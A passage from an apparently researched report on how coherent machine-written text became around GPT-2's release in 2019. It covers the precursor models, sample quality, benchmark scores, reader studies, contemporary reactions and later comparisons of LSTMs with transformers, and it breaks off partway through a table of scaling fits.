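Three raters scored 25 texts from each system on a scale from 1 to 5. The best transformer averaged 4.5 for focus, 4.5 for making clear who or what was meant, and 4.2 for structure and coherence. An LSTM with attention averaged 3.0, 3.4 and 2.3. The LSTM was a weak baseline because it had only two layers of 128 units and took just 500 tokens of source text as input.

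Many of the transformer's texts would probably count as coherent paragraphs by this report's definition, 13 months before GPT-2. But much of their coherence came from the sources. For example, the transformer's text about the law firm Dewey & LeBoeuf covers the firm's formation in 2007, its size at its height and its collapse in 2012, in a sensible order and with facts that fit together. One passage in the source text has the same facts in the same order and in almost the same words.

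Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer to write whole articles from the title alone, and the results were incoherent. "Wings Over Kansas" is an aviation website, but the title doesn't make that clear, and the network generated articles about other subjects. One describes an album by three men, which later becomes a Supremes album and then a video game soundtrack. It also lists the album as its own lead single. Another describes a 1965 event that Mel Brooks co-hosted, with reports "broadcast online". A third is about a film, and its plot summary degenerates into repetitions of an invented word, "dakhandles". The network could reproduce the form of an article about an album without keeping the details of the album consistent.

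The sources kept this transformer on topic, as repeated reminders had done for Lipton's beer reviews and Goodwin's captions. We therefore keep February 2019 as the date for scoring predictions. Someone who had predicted only coherent summaries of existing text could fairly claim that the prediction came true in January 2018.

The paper interested OpenAI's researchers because its transformer had unexpectedly learned to translate people's names into other languages without being trained to. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues named this as an inspiration for their work. They were looking for abilities that emerge from predicting text, and didn't mention the coherence of the articles.

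### The first GPT and Transformer-XL

OpenAI published the first GPT, a transformer with 117 million parameters and a context of 512 tokens, in June 2018. OpenAI first trained it to predict text and then trained it further on particular tasks, such as answering questions. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) lists it among three models that made this approach dominant in 2018 for tasks that test language understanding, but notes that how well such models could write was much less clear. The first GPT therefore became known mainly for its test scores and gave forecasters little evidence about coherent writing. The smallest version of GPT-2 was the same size and had nearly the same design, so its samples, described below, give a rough idea of what the first GPT could have written at best.

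The next precursor, *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019), made a direct claim about long texts. Dai submitted the paper on 9 January 2019, five weeks before GPT-2's release. It describes a transformer that can look back beyond a fixed length of text, because it processes text in segments and reuses what it computed for earlier ones. This method, called "segment-level recurrence" in the paper, brought back a form of the recurrence that the transformer's inventors had removed less than two years earlier.

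Dai and colleagues wrote that Transformer-XL, trained only on the roughly 100 million words of Wikipedia text in WikiText-103, could generate "reasonably coherent, novel text articles with thousands of tokens". If they were right, a model could learn to write several pages of coherent text from far less data than GPT-2's 40 gigabytes. But "reasonably" is vague, and a claim in an abstract is much weaker evidence than ratings by independent readers.

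Radford and colleagues took four of the previous records in their comparison from the Transformer-XL paper. On WikiText-103, Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 18.3 and GPT-2 had 17.5. GPT-2's result was more impressive because OpenAI had left all Wikipedia pages out of its training text. Still, the small gap suggests that Transformer-XL was a strong model of encyclopedia prose.

### How OpenAI built GPT-2

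OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a "direct scale-up" of the first GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers. Radford and colleagues also made small changes to the design and doubled the context, the maximum amount of text the network could use at once, to 1,024 tokens, or somewhat more than 700 words.

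GPT-2's developers wanted to train it on pages that a person had found worth reading. They collected links posted on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least three "karma", a score based on other users' votes. After removing duplicates, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

This is about 40 billion characters, hardly more than the 38 billion that OpenAI had used for its sentiment network two years earlier, so the quantity of text can't explain why GPT-2 wrote so much better. GPT-2's training text was far more varied, the network was much larger, and it was a transformer. Radford and colleagues left out links posted after December 2017, so nearly all of the text already existed while people were making the predictions in this report.

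Even the largest version hadn't learned everything it could from this text. It predicted new pages about as well as pages it had trained on, and its predictions were still improving when training stopped. As with the 2011 network of Sutskever and colleagues, this suggested that a larger model would do better.

### The unicorns

GPT-2's most famous sample continues a news story about scientists who discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in an Andean valley. A person wrote the first two sentences, and GPT-2 wrote the next nine paragraphs. Those paragraphs name the animals "Ovid's Unicorn", follow a biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz and his companions into the valley, and quote him on the animals' language and origins.

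No sample from 2015, including the Paul Graham imitation, is nearly as coherent as this one. Pérez keeps his name and profession for the whole article, and "he", "they" and "these creatures" nearly always have a clear meaning. The events follow a sensible order, from the expedition to the discovery to theories about where the unicorns came from. The article also reads like news, with quotations in the right places.

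The details are less consistent. The unicorns are named after "their distinctive horn", but in the next sentence they have four horns. They were previously unknown to science, yet a mystery about them has lasted almost two centuries. They speak perfect English in the prompt, but in GPT-2's continuation they speak "fairly regular English" and then something like a dialect. A "lost race of people" later becomes a "lost alien race". The article contradicts itself, so under a strict definition it isn't coherent as a whole, although several of its paragraphs are.

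The sample was also the best of ten, as Radford and colleagues state in its caption, so it shows only that GPT-2 could write this well at least once in ten tries. A model that wrote this well 7 percent of the time would have about an even chance of producing at least one such article in ten tries.

Copying does not explain GPT-2's ordinary writing, though the model could recite famous passages such as the Gettysburg Address. Radford and colleagues checked how many of the eight-word sequences in GPT-2's samples also occurred in its training text. In most samples, fewer than 1 percent did, compared with a median of 2.6 percent for human-written web pages that GPT-2 had not trained on.

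### Samples that nobody selected

OpenAI wrote that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in its training text, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, but could perform poorly on technical or obscure subjects. It also reported that the model sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly, or described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. The company chose the samples in its announcement by hand, but believed they were "not too unrepresentative".

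Readers can check this against unselected samples in the paper. For five web pages, Radford and colleagues printed continuations by the smallest and largest versions side by side. Each version received 768 tokens of the page, plenty to establish the subject, and then wrote 256 tokens, or about 180 words.

One page lists the careers of soldiers in the American Civil War and breaks off as a deserter named William Collins goes on trial. In the largest version's continuation, Collins is sentenced to be shot and then remains on active duty, and a new entry begins for a Captain James J. Dall. The form is right, with dates, regiments and promotions, but Dall is born in 1829 "during the Revolution" and joins the army in 1836, aged about seven. He has a brother also called James, and after years as a captain he is "promoted" to second lieutenant, a lower rank.

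The smallest version does worse. In its story, Collins is discharged from the military, returns to his company and becomes an engineer. He comes from New York but eventually returns "home to England". The network then ends the document and begins an unrelated news report about Russia and Syria.

On a page about Muslim Spain, both versions stay on the region's history. In the smallest version's text, the Spanish Empire exists in the 9th century BC and has a ruler called King Alfred II of Sweden. The largest version's text correctly describes Granada as the last Muslim state in Spain, but in it the Christian reconquest ends, resumes, and lasts from 1229 to 1492. Readers who don't know the dates might find the largest version's account convincing.

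Six continuations of a mint chocolate cake recipe, all by the largest version, give some idea of how much the quality varied. Nearly everything in them is about baking, though one drifts to a greeting card with kittens on it. Two look like ordinary recipes. Another calls a cake "beautifully moist" and, in the next sentence, says it has very little air or moisture. A fourth advises against using raw sugar until it has cooled down and has half a teaspoon of sugar on it, which makes no sense.

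The way a program chooses its next word also affects such samples. For these texts, Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 choose each token from only the 40 most likely, a method called top-k sampling. This excludes very unlikely tokens, which can derail a text. See and colleagues varied this number for the smallest GPT-2. With a choice of two tokens, it kept repeating "I've always been a strong man", much as Karpathy's network had repeated itself at a low temperature. When it could choose from thousands, its mix of words resembled that of human writing, but its stories made little sense. Some of the improvement since 2015 may therefore come from better sampling rather than from scale or architecture.

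### Scores for four sizes

OpenAI trained four sizes of GPT-2 on the same text, so comparing their scores shows the effect of network size. The table gives results on LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, and on the Children's Book Test, in which a model picks a missing name from ten choices. Radford and colleagues ran both tests zero-shot, without training the models on the tests' own data.

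| Parameters as first published | Corrected figure | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | Names in children's books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | – | 59.23% | 99.8 | 82.3% |
| 117 million | 124 million | 45.99% | 35.13 | 83.4% |
| 345 million | 355 million | 55.48% | 15.60 | 87.1% |
| 762 million | 774 million | 60.12% | 10.87 | 88.0% |
| 1,542 million | about 1.5 billion | 63.24% | 8.63 | 89.05% |

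OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), gives the corrected figures. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion here, but they explain why the same model appears under two names in the literature.

The previous best accuracy, 59.23 percent, came from a system that could only answer with a word from the passage, which makes the task much easier. The best ordinary language model had scored 19 percent. GPT-2 scored 52.66 percent at first. Most of its wrong answers were sensible next words that could not end the sentence, so Radford and colleagues stopped it from answering with very common words, which raised the score to 63.24 percent. The fairest measure of GPT-2's progress is therefore the rise from 19 to about 53 percent, rather than the four points between the official records.

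The smallest version had already made much of that jump. It would have scored about 35 percent without the filter, if the filter helped it as much as it helped the largest version. The previous record for perplexity, 99.8, belonged to a recurrent network with a cache, the kind of addition that Khandelwal and colleagues later tested. The smallest GPT-2 made about 43 percent of the improvement from 99.8 to 8.63, measured on the logarithmic scale that Hestness and colleagues used for error. It also slightly beat the previous record on the Children's Book Test.

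Making the network 13 times larger, with the same design and training text, accounts for the remaining 57 percent. But each doubling in size helped less than the one before. On LAMBADA, a doubling added about six points of accuracy between the two smallest versions, four between the middle two and three between the two largest.

The first 43 percent is much harder to attribute. The smallest GPT-2 differed from the earlier recurrent network in its architecture, its training text and how it split words into tokens, so any of these could have helped.

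The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a program can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. GPT-2 got 70.7 percent right, compared with a previous best of 63.7 percent and over 92 percent for people. Guessing would give about 50 percent, and the test has only 273 questions, so this was modest progress.

GPT-2 did poorly on the other test, the billion words of shuffled news sentences that Jozefowicz and colleagues had used. Its perplexity was 42.2, far worse than the 30.0 their LSTM had reached three years earlier. The LSTM had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of text, and GPT-2's long context did not help because the sentences were in random order. GPT-2's advantage was largest on text where earlier sentences help to predict later ones, as they do in a coherent paragraph.

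### What readers thought of the text

Test scores don't show whether people find the writing coherent. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested readers' judgments in two studies included in the release report. In the first, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs. For each of the three larger sizes, the researchers generated 20 continuations and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time. The figure for the two largest versions was about 75 percent, statistically similar to that for the real article.

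In the second study, nobody chose the stories by hand. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI generated 300 stories with each size of the model from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar clutter. For each size, 200 people then read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average ratings were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest. The difference between the two largest models was too small to rule out chance.

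These numbers look respectable, but they measure credibility rather than coherence, and many readers wrote that they couldn't follow a logical thread through the story. One complained that a story by the smallest of the three versions had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars, and another that a story by the middle version "contradicted itself many times". Others noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. Some suspected fake news, but nobody raised the possibility that the author wasn't human, which suggests that people in 2019 hardly expected a machine to write like this.

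See and colleagues compared the smallest GPT-2 with a specialized story-writing network, after training both on stories from Reddit. They used only automatic measures. In one, the model had to pick the original prompt for a human-written story from ten options. GPT-2 chose correctly 80 percent of the time. The specialized network did so 40 percent of the time, although it had more than twice as many parameters and a mechanism for keeping stories relevant to the prompt.

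See and colleagues also tested whether the networks could recognize the right order of sentences. They took the first 15 sentences of a story and made 14 copies, each with two neighboring sentences swapped. Both networks nearly always rated the original highest. GPT-2 rated a copy above it for 2.2 percent of stories, and the specialized network did so for 3.4 percent.

Neither wrote nearly as well as this suggests. Recognizing a good order only requires comparing finished texts, whereas a writer has to produce a text without knowing what comes next. Asked for a story about the Queen of England, GPT-2 had the Queen meet an unidentified "her", next to a plane that sat idle "at 3:26 PM on a Thursday night". See and colleagues concluded that text sampled with few restrictions clearly lacked common sense, knowledge of the world and coherence across sentences. Their conclusion applies only to the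 smallest version of GPT-2, the only one available when they ran their experiments.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested the largest version of GPT-2 with readers. They showed each of 390 people five short texts, some by the model and some by people, and asked who had written each one. The texts were stories, news articles or recipes, cut off soon after 100 words. Readers were right 57.9 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. They did best on stories, at 62 percent, and got 55 percent on recipes, which could have been chance. Another 390 people did the same with GPT-3, a much larger successor from 2020, and were right 49.9 percent of the time.

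Readers identified 56 percent of GPT-2's stories as machine-written and took the other 44 percent for human work. That 44 percent is close to the majority that the Dartmouth contest required, but the excerpts were about 100 words long and the readers had less reason to look closely. The human stories came from Reddit, unfiltered for quality, and readers mistook about a third of them for machine writing.

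More seriously, many readers weren't judging coherence at all. Clark and colleagues examined 150 explanations from readers of the GPT-3 texts and found almost twice as many remarks about form, such as spelling, grammar and style, as about content. One reader believed that AI usually has terrible grammar. Readers who look for the language errors typical of machine text in 2015 will miss errors of content, such as a captain who joined the army at seven. Solaiman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which paid online workers did no better than chance at spotting machine text, while students who had first gone through examples together did much better.

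### Which levels of coherence GPT-2 reached

GPT-2 clearly reached the first level, spelling and grammar, and usually reached the second, sense within a sentence. Most sentences in the unselected samples from the largest version make sense on their own, though the cake recipes contain an exception.

GPT-2 was less reliable at tracking people and things across sentences. The largest version could usually keep a name attached to the right person for a paragraph, and its LAMBADA score shows real progress since 2016. But it often lost facts about that person, such as age, rank or place of birth. It made such mistakes even when the facts were in its input. When Radford and colleagues had it summarize news articles, it confused details such as how many cars had crashed or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt.

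GPT-2 found it easier to stay on one subject, the fourth level, than to keep facts straight, the third. Nearly all of the largest version's unselected continuations stay on their subject to the end. The long prompts helped, but the unicorn article also stayed on its subject after a prompt of only two sentences. A model can stay on a subject mostly by choosing suitable words and events, but to keep facts straight it has to track exactly what the text has already established.

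The event people had tried to predict therefore happened in February 2019, in the sense that a machine could write a coherent paragraph on a subject the user chose, though not every time. OpenAI's estimate that it succeeded about half the time on familiar topics is the best figure available, but it comes from the model's maker and depends on what counts as "reasonable". None of these studies counted how many of GPT-2's paragraphs were free of contradictions, and the unselected samples suggest that the share was well below half for texts full of names and dates. A forecast that machines would write coherently whenever asked should be scored against a later date than 2019.

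## Who was surprised in 2019, and by what

In 2019, GPT-2's prose impressed people who had spent years with recurrent text generators, while many language researchers saw little new in how OpenAI had built it beyond its size. Both groups could be right, because one was judging the writing and the other the method. People also reacted to the tasks GPT-2 did without training for them, and to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. Much of the alarm in the press was about the withholding, so it is poor evidence of what anyone had expected machines to write.

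### The withheld model

In February, OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2 because it was worried about malicious uses of the larger ones, such as fake news and spam. It called this decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, and released the other three versions in May, August and November.

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, so their stories appeared together on 14 February. Many led with the danger. Wired's headline called the program too dangerous to make public. The Next Web thought a fair headline would have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator".

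Researchers were also annoyed, but mostly because they thought OpenAI was exaggerating. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the general reaction as amazement and concern. He wrote that academic language researchers were largely negative, complaining that the model was "nothing special" and that OpenAI had withheld it only to attract attention. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* listed François Chollet, creator of the deep learning library Keras, among the critics, and noted that outsiders couldn't fully check the results. Goldberg, who had imitated Karpathy's Shakespeare with a counting program in 2015, joked about the secrecy, but it is unclear from his jokes whether the text itself surprised him.

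OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* disputed the common view that wider access to AI is always good.

Because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, most outsiders could experiment only with the smaller versions until November, and knew the largest only from samples that OpenAI had published. Two people who disagreed about GPT-2 that spring may have had in mind versions that differed 13-fold in size.

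### Two people who had used the older networks

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, had generated text with character-level recurrent networks in 2015 and 2016. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, which he began in February 2019, he wrote that OpenAI's best samples were more lifelike than any output he had seen from such a network. He wrote that they could be "entire semi-coherent stories which can almost fool a sloppy reader".

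Branwen then trained the smallest GPT-2 further on about three million lines of poetry from old books. The new poems kept to a theme better than his earlier ones, sometimes rhymed, and were occasionally a pleasure to read. Others had the familiar fault of repeating themselves. One early sample describes the evening tide for several dozen lines, then repeats "With a love that never will" and close variants until it breaks off. Scott Alexander, a blogger, reviewed the poems in Slate Star Codex's *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry* (2019) and couldn't decide whether the repetition in one of them was a fault or a poetic device.

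That uncertainty shows why poetry is a lenient test. Branwen noted that readers don't necessarily expect a poem to make sense, and that a machine can produce many for a person to choose from. His comparison is good evidence that GPT-2 kept to a theme better than the older networks, but weak evidence that it kept facts straight.

Janelle Shane, whose blog AI Weirdness covers the odd things neural networks produce, came closer to a direct comparison. In 2018 she trained torch-rnn, a recurrent generator, on 10,096 opening lines for novels. It invented words and struggled to write more than a few words at a time. In *How to begin a novel* (2019), she reported that she had trained the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on the same lines and that the results were "DRAMATICALLY better". The sentences were grammatical and had the rhythm of a novel's opening, and some were so good that she suspected plagiarism.

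But she had picked out the good lines, and she wrote that tedious ones were more typical. In one of those, a character called Felix the Paw is sitting in his favorite restaurant when his father, Cincinnata, comes in to say goodbye to the restaurant. An opening line is also only one sentence, so the test hardly measures the upper levels of coherence. And GPT-2 had been trained on 40 gigabytes of other text before it was trained on her opening lines, while the recurrent network was trained only on the opening lines. The comparison can't separate the effects of the models' design from those of their size and training text.

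Shane had also tried the smallest GPT-2 in February, within days of its release. She found it far more coherent than any network she had trained, and better at staying on its subject from one sentence to the next. But its recipes were hardly better, and the numbering in its list of ten favorite animals went back to three after reaching five.

Branwen and Shane give the best evidence of how the prose changed, because each had kept output from older networks and could compare it with GPT-2's. But they were comparing GPT-2 with earlier text rather than with an earlier forecast, so they may have expected something like it even if they found it much better.

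### A good plot with the wrong details

Alexander first reacted to GPT-2 four days after the announcement, in Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), where he examined its battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. He found the big picture "beautiful". The heroes attack, the orcs defend themselves, and the right characters turn up and make speeches about bravery. "But the details are a mess," he added. People appear and vanish, the fight becomes the last battle in Middle-earth without any consequence, and it is unclear whether there is one magic ring or two.

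Alexander thought GPT-2's writing read like a dream. One explanation he considered was that keeping characters and context consistent might be the hardest part of predicting language, so a weak system would fail at it first. This fits the unselected samples, in which GPT-2 was better at staying on topic than at keeping the facts it had stated consistent.

He also printed GPT-2's answer to a homework question about the causes of the US Civil War. One of his readers thought it would probably earn a B in an ordinary high-school class. Another thought the average student was a bit more coherent, if only because finding so many irrelevant facts would take a student effort. A third came away thinking that school essays are bad rather than that the machine was good. The essay credits Thomas Jefferson with a well-known sentence about the Constitution that John Adams wrote, and it never settles on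 a cause of the war, so it would hardly have met the 2016 survey's standard of high grades.

Readers may have judged GPT-2's prose generously, and been more surprised by it, partly because they read it quickly. Sarah Constantin made a similar argument in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, going through the unicorn article sentence by sentence. She asked why the name "Ovid's Unicorn" would refer to a horn, and how unicorns could descend from a human and a unicorn when a unicorn would already have to exist. Hanson had warned in 2017 that audiences overestimate the understanding behind talk that merely sounds right.

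Alexander credited the model with a rudimentary understanding of the war. A machine learning researcher objected that it was just a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet. Alexander replied that people also write by blending what they have read, only more finely (SSC Podcast, 2019). They disagreed about whether very fine blending amounts to understanding, and they could have done so while agreeing about every sample, so better prose alone couldn't settle the dispute.

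### Tasks without training

Some people were surprised less by GPT-2's prose than by its ability to summarize an article or translate a little, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Radford told VentureBeat that these early results were "super exciting" because his team had not explicitly trained the model for either task.

The same article quotes OpenAI as reporting a "rough consensus within the organization" that these results were "qualitatively different from prior ones". This is the closest thing to a record of how its staff felt as a group. But OpenAI was explaining why it had withheld the model, so it had a reason to stress how unusual the results were.

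Jeffrey Wu, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, told VentureBeat that more scale might keep bringing gains, or that performance might level off and require new research. OpenAI's staff had no firm expectation about which would happen and were still working on the question.

Sutskever was more confident. In October 2019 he told The New Yorker that GPT-2 would do "amazing things" if given the computing power and data. He also claimed that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding, according to The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He and his co-authors had made a similar argument about recurrent networks in 2011. He is one of the few people with similar views on record before and after GPT-2.

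Branwen's views changed much more. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), he recalled that in the mid-2000s he had dismissed the idea that enough computing power would lead to the right algorithms as "magical thinking", because he believed that good algorithms required deep insight. He became less sure during the 2010s, as networks grew and people kept finding new uses for them. GPT-2's response to prompts and its summaries then shocked him, and he wondered whether the believers in computing power had been right. He regards GPT-3, the much larger model of 2020, as the decisive test.

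Branwen also thinks most people overlooked the best warning, the scaling paper by Hestness and colleagues. He said it should have been the most important paper of 2017, but it had no immediate use and researchers were busy with other things.

### The case that GPT-2 was nothing new

The simplicity of GPT-2's method disappointed some people. In a MetaFilter thread about OpenAI's announcement, one reader found it "somewhat depressing that there’s no big new idea", just a fairly simple network, a huge dataset and a budget of millions. The reader had apparently hoped that progress would require a new idea, even if they had never predicted it would. A linguist in the thread was relieved that a large network nobody could interpret didn't explain how language works. Linguists had sometimes feared that engineers would "solve" their subject by building a system that worked.

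Specialists in Germany gave a similar account of the method in statements that Science Media Center's *OpenAI* collected shortly after the announcement. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt called the changes since the first GPT minimal. He said the idea that a model trained on enough text could serve many purposes had already been circulating, and it was nice to see it apparently confirmed. Wolfram Burgard of the University of Freiburg saw no clear qualitative breakthrough, but thought that training a system with so many parameters so well was new. Lena Frischlich, a media psychologist in Münster, pointed out that if about half the texts on familiar topics made sense, as OpenAI reported, the other half didn't.

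Among the specialists, Sebastian Rudolph of Dresden considered the amount of training text the main reason for GPT-2's performance, and Andreas Hotho of Würzburg thought it let the model make connections over longer passages. But the amount can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 2017 review network was trained on almost as much.

Radford also gave the design some credit, telling VentureBeat that attention lets GPT-2 look back at earlier words. After a title such as "mister", it can search the earlier text for likely names. So "no new idea" was true of GPT-2 compared with the first GPT, but not compared with the networks of 2015.

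Lipton, whose recurrent network had written beer reviews in 2015, found GPT-2's results interesting but not surprising, and he made the fullest case that GPT-2 was incremental. A reader in the thread about OpenAI quoted him as calling it good work but "science-as-usual", the kind of advance to expect within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong laboratories. He had thought since 2015 that machine-written text could be dangerous, because his networks could already imitate individual reviewers.

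The events of 2018 support Lipton on the method, since OpenAI had already published the first GPT and its general approach had become standard. In December 2018, Google researchers used a transformer to write piano music, and Lipton, a musician himself, was surprised by how well the pieces held together. That may be part of why GPT-2 didn't surprise him in February 2019.

The same events were much less informative about the prose. Google's summarizing transformer relied on source documents, the first GPT was known mainly for its test scores, and BERT, the most celebrated language model of 2018, was trained to fill in gaps rather than continue a text. Someone could have known about every component of GPT-2 at Christmas 2018 without knowing that combining them in a larger model would produce the unicorn article.

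Lipton was right that OpenAI had no special technology, but he somewhat underestimated how long others would take to catch up. The replications took months instead of weeks, even though the people attempting them knew that the method worked. Branwen notes that later in 2019, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen trained their own version with 1.5 billion parameters, and Branwen thought its samples were good, though perhaps not quite as good as OpenAI's. Connor Leahy trained a model of that size by himself, but it was much weaker. In *Addendum*, he explained that he decided not to release it partly because doing so would undermine his overall message.

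Another dismissal came from a forum reader, who said GPT-2 merely stitched together stock phrases and changed the subjects and objects. OpenAI's check for copied text is evidence against the copying of long passages, but it doesn't rule out short stock phrases. The reader's better point, which the check doesn't address, was that the unicorn article mentions "this odd phenomenon" without having described one.

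### Fluent text and doubts about understanding

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks succeed with language when they can apply general rules, such as adding "-ed" to any regular verb, and that many popular designs couldn't do this. His argument gave readers a reason to doubt that a network with no grammar built in would write well, though he wasn't forecasting machine prose and he accepted that some networks could learn such rules.

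In a 2020 article in The Gradient, Marcus called GPT-2's fluency "a major advance" and was impressed by how well it kept to a topic and to the people in a passage. He then tested whether it could keep track of simple events. Given a prompt that put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave 24 cookies. On his small benchmark, it was right about 20.6 percent of the time. He concluded that GPT-2 had no idea what it was talking about, and that researchers should consider investing in other approaches.

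Marcus's examples describe GPT-2 well and fit the mistakes about ages and ranks in its unselected samples. They were a poor guide to the limits of the approach, because larger transformers later learned to answer such questions easily. He also treated GPT-2 as a test of Hinton's thought vectors, an idea that fits transformers poorly.

Other readers were just as divided about what the fluent text implied. In *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*, a discussion among machine learning practitioners, one participant saw no breakthrough in language understanding. The post *Implications of GPT-2* took the opposite view and described a hypothetical later version that could convincingly play one side of a Turing test, then stand in for AI safety researchers. A commenter replied that GPT-2 was no step towards passing strong versions of the test.

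### How far to trust the accounts

Very few of these people had written down what they expected, so it is hard to check how surprised they were. Branwen's accounts are compatible with one another, but their emphasis changed. In 2019 he praised the prose. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020, he recalled that GPT-2 had "surprised everyone" with both its understanding and its writing, which overlooks Lipton and the German specialists. By 2024 he was emphasizing prompts and summaries.

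He also misremembered when at least one event happened. In both 2020 and 2024 he associated the "sentiment neuron" with the first GPT, a transformer, but OpenAI had found it a year earlier in a recurrent network. This small error makes the move to transformers look tidier than it was. In the same 2020 essay he admitted he was also surprised that GPT-3 had continued to benefit from scale, because he had suspected that the gains were starting to slow.

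The feature in The New Yorker (2019) describes the skin prickling on the back of the reporter's neck when he read a completion suggested by his email program. This vivid reaction was not to a paragraph by GPT-2.

Hindsight affects the unsurprised just as much. People can easily call an idea "in the air" once somebody has made it work, but in 2015 Lipton had predicted only that related models would "eventually" help with dialogue. The researcher Sebastian Ruder did predict, in July 2018, that training models on general text first would transform language processing, as a similar approach had transformed computer vision. He was right, but his prediction concerned how well machines would perform language tasks, not whether they would write a coherent page.

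## Controlled comparisons of recurrent networks and transformers since GPT-2

Later experiments suggest that GPT-2 needed both its size and its design, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computation. Comparing GPT-2 with the networks of 2015, such as the one Karpathy trained on Linux code, isn't enough to establish this, since they differed in too many ways.

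| | Karpathy's Linux network, 2015 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 10 million | 1.5 billion |
| Training text | 474 MB of computer code | 40 GB of web pages |
| Design | LSTM | Transformer |
| Token | A single character | Usually a word or a piece of one |
| Choice of next token | Any character, at a chosen temperature | One of the 40 most likely tokens |

The network grew about 150-fold and the text about 84-fold. The text grew only about 20-fold in tokens, because a GPT-2 token averages roughly four characters. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, one pass through the training text took about 3,000 times as much computation for GPT-2 as for Karpathy's network. The design, the tokens, the kind of text and the sampling changed along with the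 scale.

### Same text and same context

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, including Radford and Wu, removed most of these differences. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, an extended version of GPT-2's training set, and gave both a context of 1,024 tokens. They then compared the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) at different positions in the context for networks with similar numbers of parameters, not counting the vocabulary embeddings.

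The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens early in the context, but worse on later ones. Since the text and the context length were the same, the difference must come from the design or from how well each design trains.

It makes sense that the gap grows further into a passage. An LSTM has little to remember at the tenth token, but by the 800th it may need information it didn't keep, which a transformer can still look up. The result also fits Khandelwal and colleagues' earlier finding that LSTMs lose the order of words beyond the most recent 50, though the networks in this comparison had trained on far more text.

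This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring coherence. The early tokens cover roughly the first sentence or two, a length at which recurrent networks were already fluent by 2016, while the later tokens have to stay consistent with what came before. But a network can also predict later tokens better by matching the passage's topic or style more closely, so the loss doesn't measure how many contradictions each network would have written.

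During training, transformers learned short-range patterns first and longer ones only later, much as Karpathy's LSTM had done on *War and Peace*. Larger transformers predicted better at every position except the first, and their loss fell faster as the preceding text grew longer. Model size, like architecture, therefore affected how well a model used distant text.

The paper is best known as evidence that scale matters, and its results for transformers support that. Each doubling of the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent, from tiny networks to ones as large as GPT-2. The proportions of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. But these are variations within a single design, and architecture in general does matter, since the same paper shows LSTMs falling behind transformers.

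### An advantage that grows with computation

Kaplan and colleagues compared networks by size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked how much computation each design needs to reach the same loss, and whether the answer changes as the budget grows. Their method was to train three families of networks from scratch:

- The LSTM had one layer and mostly followed the best practice of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which did worse at every size.
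- The "retro" transformer approximated the original design of 2017.
- The "modern" transformer had four later improvements, including a better way of encoding the positions of tokens and a different schedule for the size of the training steps.

All three used GPT-2's tokens and the same collection of web pages, and the researchers tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for each family. The LSTMs had up to 20.5 million parameters and the transformers up to 29 million. For each family, the researchers took the lowest loss reached at each budget and fitted the curve

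$$L(C) = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training and $L$ is the loss. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss a perfect model would still have, because text can't be predicted exactly. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest of the loss falls as $C$ grows, and the last column is calculated from $\alpha$.

| Network | $A$ | $\alpha$ | Fall in the removable loss from 10 times more computation |
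|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19.3% |

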